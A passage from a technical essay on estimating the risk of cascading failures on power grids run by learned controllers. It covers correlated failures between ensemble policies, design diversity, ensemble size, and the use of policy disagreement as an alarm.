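Under Drouin and colleagues' sampling rule, the analyst groups the components whose failure probabilities come from the same data, draws one value for each group in each run, and uses it for every member. Groups with separate data get separate draws. The same rule applies to sites with identical weights, except that the analyst draws one policy from the ensemble in each run and uses it at every site. The same policy may be safer on one grid than on another, so the analyst has to simulate it on each. If utilities choose their own settings, such as the loading threshold above which the controller acts, the analyst should draw the weights once per run and then apply each site's settings.

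Separately trained copies are harder to analyze because they differ but are still related. In the two-site example, every training run may have its own 2% chance of going wrong, in which case two separately trained copies both fail with probability 0.01%. Or 2% of the recipes the vendor might have used may always produce dangerous policies. Training a new copy for each site then doesn't help, and the probability that both fail is still 0.5%.

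A hierarchical model covers both possibilities and the cases between them. It divides the cascade probability of a policy into an overall mean and three effects:

$$p=\bar p+c+a+b .$$

Here c is the effect of data or a simulator that several vendors share, a is the effect of the rest of a vendor's recipe, and b is the effect of the individual training run. If the effects are independent, the chance that two sites both fail is $\bar p^2$ plus the variances of the effects they share.

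The nested design described earlier supplies these variances. In its invented example, the recipe contributed a variance of 12.5 squared percentage points and the run contributed 2. Suppose these are the true values, the mean is 5%, and 4 of the 12.5 comes from a simulator that all vendors use.

| What the two sites run | Effects in common | Shared variance | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
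| Identical weights | Simulator, recipe, run | 14.5 | 0.395% |
| Separately trained copies from one vendor | Simulator, recipe | 12.5 | 0.375% |
| Different vendors, same simulator | Simulator | 4 | 0.29% |
| Different vendors, nothing in common | None | 0 | 0.25% |

In this example, training a separate copy for each site removes little of the dependence between sites, because most of the uncertainty is about the training recipe. Separate training would remove much more of it if some runs of the recipe produced good controllers and others produced bad ones.

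The outer loop can draw a simulator, then a recipe for each vendor, then a trained policy for each separately trained copy. The analyst then doesn't need to assume a bell curve for each effect, which could produce negative probabilities. Copies from one recipe should get different policies from the ensemble. If the analyst samples with replacement from four seeds per recipe, two sites with the same recipe will get the same policy a quarter of the time, and the simulation will overstate how alike they are.

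When a vendor staggers software updates, the analyst draws one policy for each version, keeps a timetable of which version each site runs, and looks up the version in service whenever a line fails. Suppose the vendor has updated five of ten sites and each version has an independent 2% chance of being dangerous. The chance that all ten sites have a dangerous policy falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one site has one rises from 2% to almost 4%. These probabilities change less if the vendor starts each update from the current weights.

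Updating a few sites first can also expose a bad version before it spreads. With the numbers from the two-site example, a controller that survives five line losses at a trial site has about a 0.06% chance of being dangerous, down from 2%. To count this benefit, the simulation has to include the vendor's rule for halting an update. The benefit is much smaller if dangerous policies fail after one line loss in a hundred instead of one in two, since surviving five losses would then barely lower the 2%.

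### Does it help to use different controllers?

Software engineers have tested this idea in systems with two versions of a program, either of which can keep the system safe. Separate teams write the versions, hoping they won't fail on the same occasion. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, conclude from experiments published in 1986 and 1991, and from theoretical work, that engineers cannot assume the versions fail independently. The probability that both fail together is usually higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Airbus flight-control software, which uses diverse designs, has a long record with apparently no critical failure. This is good evidence that the whole system is reliable, but it doesn't establish that its parts fail independently.

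Independently developed versions can fail together because some situations are difficult for everyone. Let h(x) be the chance that a newly trained controller fails when it faces disturbance x. Two independently trained controllers that face the same disturbance both fail with probability

$$\mathbb E\big[h(x)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[h(x)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(h(x)\big).$$

If 1% of disturbances are hard, and each of the two controllers independently fails on half of those and on no others, each has a failure rate of 0.5%. They fail together on 0.25% of disturbances, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates. The equation has the same form as the one for the two valves, but it averages over disturbances instead of policies.

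This result applies fully to a main controller and a backup on one grid, because both face the same disturbance. Two regions with unrelated line losses have a lower risk of joint failure. The chance that both meet a hard disturbance is 0.01%, so both controllers fail with probability 0.0025%, as independence would predict. A storm that creates the same difficult conditions in both regions makes joint failure more likely again. Using different vendors therefore protects best against unrelated faults in separate regions, and less well against a widespread emergency.

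Two different controllers can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If one fails only when line 3 is lost and the other only when line 9 is lost, they never fail on the same disturbance. Littlewood and Povyakalo accept that this can happen but know of no way to show it with high confidence for a particular system.

Another option is to back up a complicated controller with one so simple that it may never fail. The chance that both fail is then at most the complicated controller's failure probability multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any fault. For instance, if a learned controller fails in 1% of double outages and there is a 5% chance that its backup has a fault, the chance that both fail in a double outage is at most 0.05%. This bound allows for the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails every time the learned controller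 does. But the backup must be able to handle every emergency alone, and a simple switching rule may not be able to save a badly damaged grid even if its code is perfect.

The two numbers in that product are uncertain, and an analyst's doubts about them may be related, perhaps because the same simulator supplied the evidence for both. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate how much related doubts can matter. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the main controller's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that the chance of a fault in the backup is below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives 10⁻⁷. But if the 5% doubts coincide and both limits are badly wrong, the average failure probability could be about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that the two numbers never exceed 0.001 and 0.1, the upper bound on that average falls below 10⁻⁵.

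They also prove that an assessor can safely multiply the averages of two uncertain probabilities after adding one standard deviation to each. The same inequality applies to two sites when the relationship between their controllers' vendors is unknown. In the original two-site example, each probability has an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 7%, so the bound is 0.08², or 0.64%. A tighter version of the inequality gives 0.5%, which is exactly the result of the shared draw. The shared draw is therefore the worst case for a double failure when an analyst cannot tell how closely two controllers are related, provided that both have the same distribution of p(π) and that the sites fail independently once the policies are known. It also gives the lowest chance of at least one failure.

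### When training runs agree

A training method that makes separate runs behave alike can remove the diversity that separate training would have provided. Suppose each run has an independent 2% chance of producing a dangerous policy, and a controller with a dangerous policy fails half the time, independently of other controllers. A new method then makes all runs from a recipe agree, with a 2% chance that they agree on dangerous behaviour. The average failure probability of one controller is still 1%, so tests of one controller would show no change. But the chance that two separately trained copies both fail rises from 0.01% to 0.5%.

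Agreement between runs can also be an improvement. If the method works by preventing the occasional bad run, every copy becomes safe and the chance of a double failure falls to zero. But a measure of agreement would be just as high if all the runs shared a flaw. Skin classifiers that rely on doctors' ink marks share such a flaw, and the five 14-bus networks that lost similar amounts of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions may too.

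How a method achieves agreement also matters. QED makes runs more alike by making their actions more random. Random choices at two sites need not coincide, so a harmful switch is less likely to happen at both. That protection disappears if operators always take the most probable action. It can also disappear if the vendor ships every copy with the same random seed, because controllers that meet the same sequence of states would then make the same choices.

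## How many policies are needed, and what can all of them miss?

The risk that many sites fail together depends heavily on how often training produces a dangerous policy. An analyst who trains too few policies can miss the dangerous ones and underestimate how often they occur. But even a very large ensemble can be misleading if all its policies have the same flaw.

### Finding a rare policy

If 5% of training runs yield a dangerous policy, the chance that M runs contain none is $0.95^M$. For 20 runs, that is 36%, so more than a third of analysts who trained 20 policies would find nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous policy, an analyst needs 59 runs. In general, if a share f of runs is dangerous, the number needed for a probability C of finding one is

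$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-f)} .$$

A share of 1% requires 299 runs.

By the same reasoning, finding no dangerous policies in an ensemble is only limited evidence that they are rare. If none of 20 policies is dangerous, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce dangerous policies is the f for which $(1-f)^{20}=0.05$, or 13.9%. Suppose all 20 have a cascade probability of 0.2%, and a dangerous policy would have one of 20%. The ensemble's average is 0.2%, but if 13.9% of training runs produced dangerous policies, the true average would be almost 3%.

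Simulating more disturbances per policy can't remove this limit, because it only shows more about the policies already trained. It does help if a dangerous policy might go unnoticed. Suppose such a policy fails only in a rare kind of storm, and each policy's set of disturbances has a 50% chance of including one. Each training run then has only a 2.5% chance of revealing a dangerous policy, so the analyst needs 119 runs instead of 59. Adding enough disturbances to make the storm almost certain to appear brings the number back to 59, but more simulation can't lower it further.

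An analyst can choose the ensemble's size by deciding how large an addition to the average cascade probability would matter. If dangerous policies have a cascade probability of 20% and make up 0.5% of all policies, they add 0.1 percentage points to the average. A 95% chance of finding at least one of them requires 598 training runs. Few analysts could complete that many runs for a controller that takes days to train, so they should report the upper bound along with the average.

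These numbers also depend on the runs being independent draws from q(π). Twenty policies from four recipes, with five seeds each, may be much less informative than twenty independent draws. If each recipe's policies are either all safe or all dangerous, the analyst effectively has four draws, and the upper bound on the dangerous share rises from 13.9% to 53%.

### Errors that every policy shares

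Suppose a training simulator rates line 7 at 120 megawatts, but the real line can carry only 100. Every policy trained in that simulator may learn to leave the line alone at 110 megawatts, because that is 92% of the simulated rating. But it is 110% of the real rating, and under the tripping rule in Zhou and colleagues' simulator, a line at that level has a 20% chance of failing in each round. Twenty policies could all agree on this mistake. If the analyst's cascade simulator uses the same incorrect rating, the estimated cascade probability will not reflect the problem either.

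Let b be the error that all the policies' estimates have in common. If each policy gets enough simulation to make chance negligible, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the between-policy variance. In the earlier 20-policy example, the corresponding standard deviation was about 4.4 percentage points. With a shared error of 2 points, the two terms are equal at about five policies. Going from 20 policies to 1,000 would reduce the typical error only from 2.2 to 2.0 points. The analyst can estimate the between-policy variance from the ensemble, but b does not show up in the differences between policies at all.

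The policies in an ensemble are likely to share errors in extreme states. Many networks are built from units whose output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Far from the training data, the gap between two actions' scores tends to grow in proportion to the distance. A wider gap makes the preferred action more probable, so a policy can become more certain as states become less familiar. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that standard policies of this type are overconfident for extreme inputs. They also warn that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to produce meaningful uncertainty there. If the policies have learned similar slopes, they will all become certain of the same action.

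Wider networks may also disagree less, as Dern and colleagues' random-feature models did. One possible reason, given in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), is that a large network can itself behave like an ensemble. If each member of an ensemble is an average of k networks with independent errors, the variance between members is 1/k as large. The paper proves that uncertainty collapses in this way for ensembles of ensembles and finds a similar collapse in wider networks. A small spread between large networks is therefore not evidence that they are right.

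### When several actions are equally good

Policies can also disagree when nothing is wrong. Ten sound policies might split evenly between two equally good switches and still have the same cascade probability.

A single policy's probabilities are an ambiguous sign of uncertainty. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) point out that a low probability for the preferred action may only mean that another action is just as good. Some training methods also reward a policy for staying random, which lowers that probability further. They therefore measure how much several networks' outputs differ, but even deterministic networks can differ because they pick different actions that are equally good.

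A controller can be unprepared for a state that appears in its training record. If its algorithm learns only from the current policy's experience, the controller may meet certain states early in training, learn to avoid them, and then forget how to handle them. For example, a grid controller that caused many double outages in its first hours of training could handle them poorly by the end.

Eilers, Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation with Overlapping Alternative Predictions*, tried to distinguish unfamiliar states from states with several equally good actions in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares. They counted how often an ensemble chose each action and used the variance of those counts, adjusted for the ensemble's behaviour in familiar states. The method identified potentially unsafe states near new objects and could distinguish them from states with several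 good actions. In later work, Eilers, Burton and colleagues argue that the method could serve as an external observer in the safety case for a learned system.

To estimate a cascade more directly, the analyst can start every policy from the same state, simulate what follows, and compare the outcomes.

### Does disagreement give a warning?

Researchers have tested whether disagreement between policies can show that a controller is in unfamiliar conditions or about to fail. If so, analysts could use this disagreement to find the emergencies that most need simulation, and operators could use it as an alarm.

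In an early test with encouraging results, *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained a network with ten heads and used the variance of the heads' outputs to measure unfamiliarity. In one task, an agent learned to walk from the left room of a small grid to the right. The researchers then moved the start and the goal step by step until the two had swapped sides. In the other, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad that they moved further and further from its training positions.

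The detector generally became more accurate as the changes grew. Its best F1 score on the landing task was 0.903 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that the detector detects. A version based on dropout gave erratic results with no clear relation to the size of the change.

The alarm threshold was the average score in familiar states plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar states would set off the alarm. A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so its operators would get about 46 false alarms daily.

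In more recent work, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested disagreement as an alarm for failure itself. Their policies turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a finished action, using a network that supplies the direction and speed of each step. The KL divergence between two policies' action distributions is then

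$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^1\,\|\,P^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\ \mathbb E\Big[\big\|u_s^1(x_s)-u_s^2(x_s)\big\|^2\Big]\,ds ,$$

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, $x_s$ is the partly formed action under policy 1, and $u_s^1$ and $u_s^2$ are the two policies' velocities. A difference at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one at s = 0.5. The researchers approximate this with the velocities of trained networks and call the result velocity-field disagreement.

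The alarm threshold was set using 10 or 20 successful attempts per task, and the policies were then tested with changes such as new camera angles and unfamiliar objects in the background. With two policies, the alarm had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't. The alarm stayed silent for 81% of successes, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures. If a grid controller with such an alarm failed after 50 of 1,000 line losses, the alarm would catch about 32 of those failures and would also sound for about 180 of the 950 losses that the controller handled successfully.

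On the real robot, four policies reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 73% for two. Two policies may therefore be enough for a useful alarm, although they are far too few to estimate how often training goes wrong. Römer and colleagues made all of the policies by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same data, in a different order each time, so any blind spot in that model could remain in every copy.

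### What the disagreement measures

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found that much of this measure's apparent success reflected which tasks the training data covered. They trained pairs of SmolVLA policies, the type Cowling used, with three seeds. The training data initially covered only three of the ten test tasks. Across the tasks, greater disagreement went with lower success, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.75, but the number of demonstrations of each task correlated more strongly with success, at 0.82.

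Within a task, disagreement was little better than chance at predicting which starting positions would lead to failure. After the researchers had added some demonstrations, a randomly chosen failure had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen success 55% of the time. This is partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed before the attempt could predict.

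In another experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the conditions within each task, for example by rewording instructions or blacking out a camera. The 55% figure then rose to 75%, so disagreement can help when conditions differ in ways that affect the policy. But it was a weak signal of a 3-centimetre error in the robot's reported hand position, scoring 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A simple check on the position reading alone detected this error perfectly. A faulty load meter on a power grid could similarly give every policy a plausible but false reading, so an operator should not rely on disagreement to catch it.

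Keller and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity with a single policy by comparing its internal representation of a situation with its representations of training examples. Across tasks, this method predicted success about as well as disagreement between two policies did. An analyst could use something similar to find emergencies unlike the training data before starting more training runs. Unfamiliar conditions aren't always harmful, though. Some changes that the method detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points.

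Disagreement among policies can stay low even during an obvious failure. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained five policies to imitate an expert driver in a car-racing game, each on a different resample of the demonstrations. They then trained another policy with a reward of +1 when disagreement among the five was below a threshold and −1 when it was above. For one type of learner, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car scored badly or left the track. The study has only one training run for each configuration, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

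The formula for the score may be part of the reason. The score for an action a is $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, where Σ describes how much the five policies' actions vary. An action of zero always scores zero, however much the policies disagree. If a grid controller represented "do nothing" as zero, the score would never flag a failure to act.

### Checking the predictions

An analyst can test an ensemble by predicting the behaviour of a policy outside it, for example by withholding each training run in turn and predicting its cascade probability from the others. In the earlier 20-policy example, an analyst who withheld the dangerous policy would predict from the other 19 that it causes about 3 cascades in 1,000 disturbances, when it causes 200.

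Counting such misses has limited use. If 20 policies all perform differently, exactly one is worse than the other 19. Withholding each policy in turn and checking whether it is worse than the rest will therefore always find one miss in 20, even if the whole ensemble is wrong. New training runs give a fairer test, although they can't reveal a mistake in the simulator if they use the same one.

Withholding a whole recipe is a harder test than withholding one seed. In the earlier example with three rewards, an analyst who withholds one seed from the most dangerous reward still has three similar policies to predict it from. If the analyst withholds all four of that reward's seeds, the remaining policies predict an average of 3%, but the true average is 9%. This tests how well the ensemble predicts results for a recipe it doesn't include, but only for recipes someone has thought to train.

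A vendor's next release provides a test that the analyst doesn't control. Before the release, the analyst can record what share of the ensemble would make each switch in a fixed set of simulated double outages, and a 90% range for the new controller's cascade probability. The vendor then runs the new controller through the same tests. Comparing the results with the predictions can expose undisclosed changes to the recipe or a wrong assumption about how the vendor selects policies. But evidence builds slowly with one release a year. If the analyst's 90% ranges cover only 70% of releases, five in a row still have a 17% chance of falling inside them. And because the tests are simulated, good predictions don't show that the real grid would respond as simulated.

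Once a controller is in service, the analyst can compare predicted and observed frequencies. Cascades are usually too rare for this comparison to be informative. After 100 line losses without a cascade, the 95% upper bound on the cascade probability is still about 3%. More frequent events are easier to check. If every policy in the ensemble switches after about 30% of line losses, but the real controller switches after 50 of 100, the gap is more than four standard errors and the ensemble probably doesn't represent the controller. If all the sites run the same policy, even a long record from many of them can't confirm how often training produces a dangerous one. If the record includes no double outages during a heatwave, the analyst also can't use it to test the predictions for those.

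The comparison should use actual frequencies, because a correct ranking isn't enough. An ensemble whose cascade probabilities are all ten times too low can still rank the emergencies correctly. Römer and colleagues describe their measure as well calibrated because tasks with more disagreement tend to have lower success rates, but that doesn't make a disagreement score a probability of failure.

### Bounds instead of weights

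Suppose the analyst knows that the vendor used one of the three rewards, with average cascade probabilities of 2, 4 and 9%, but has no evidence about which. Equal weights give an average of 5%. If the analyst then splits the last reward into two slightly different versions, both with an average of 9%, equal weights give 6%, even though the analyst has learned nothing about the vendor.

Some statisticians therefore prefer to keep every set of weights that the evidence allows and report the lowest and highest results. Here, the average lies between 2 and 9% whatever the weights. If the analyst is confident that the last reward has a weight of no more than 30%, the highest possible average falls to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4, or 5.5%. To calculate such bounds, the outer loop of the simulation searches for the weights that give the lowest and highest averages instead of drawing policies from a single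 distribution.

A set of probability distributions used in this way is called a credal set. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed basing decisions on such sets as a reasonable alternative to Bayesian decisions. It also notes that deciding which models are plausible enough to include is a major difficulty. The paper chooses models by their relative likelihood, which is a model's likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model.

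The analyst still has to choose a cut-off. In the earlier example of a log with ten alarms, the dangerous policy has a relative likelihood of (0.6/0.9)¹⁰, or 1.7%. A cut-off of 5% excludes it and gives an upper bound of 1% on the cascade probability. Lowering the cut-off to 1% keeps the policy in the ensemble and raises the upper bound to 30%.

The main objection to bounds is that a utility often has to make a choice that they don't settle. Suppose its existing control system has a cascade probability of 5%, which lies within the new system's range of 2 to 5.5%. The utility could compare worst cases and keep the old system, but it would then be basing its decision on the least favourable weights, even if hardly anyone believed them. If it installs the new system to reduce cascades, it is acting as if the average were below 5%, which is a judgement about the weights. Bounds can also become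 too wide to help. If the analyst includes every conceivable recipe, the range may run from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

Bounds are most useful for showing whether the weights matter. If the existing system had a cascade probability of 10%, the new one would be better under any of the three rewards, so there would be no need to agree on how likely each reward was. When the weights do matter, the analyst should state them and show how far they would have to change to reverse the decision.

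A report can give the results for each recipe alongside one weighted mean. The weights here are invented and stand for the analyst's judgement about the vendor.

| Reward | Policies trained | Cascade probability across seeds | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1–4% | 2% | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 3–6% | 4% | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 8–11% | 9% | 0.2 |
| All, weighted | 12 | 1–11% | 4% | 1.0 |

With a weighted mean of 4%, the new controller is preferable to a system with a cascade probability of 5%. If the ratio between A and B stays the same, the decision reverses once the weight on C exceeds 36%. The 4% figure therefore doesn't support installation for a reader who thinks the vendor probably used reward C.

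The table should come with a list of everything the 12 policies have in common, such as the training simulator, the line ratings and the tripping rule. For each item, the list should show whether the analyst tried an alternative and how much the result changed. If the analyst tried none, the 1–11% range covers only differences between rewards and seeds, and a wrong line rating could put the real cascade probability outside it.
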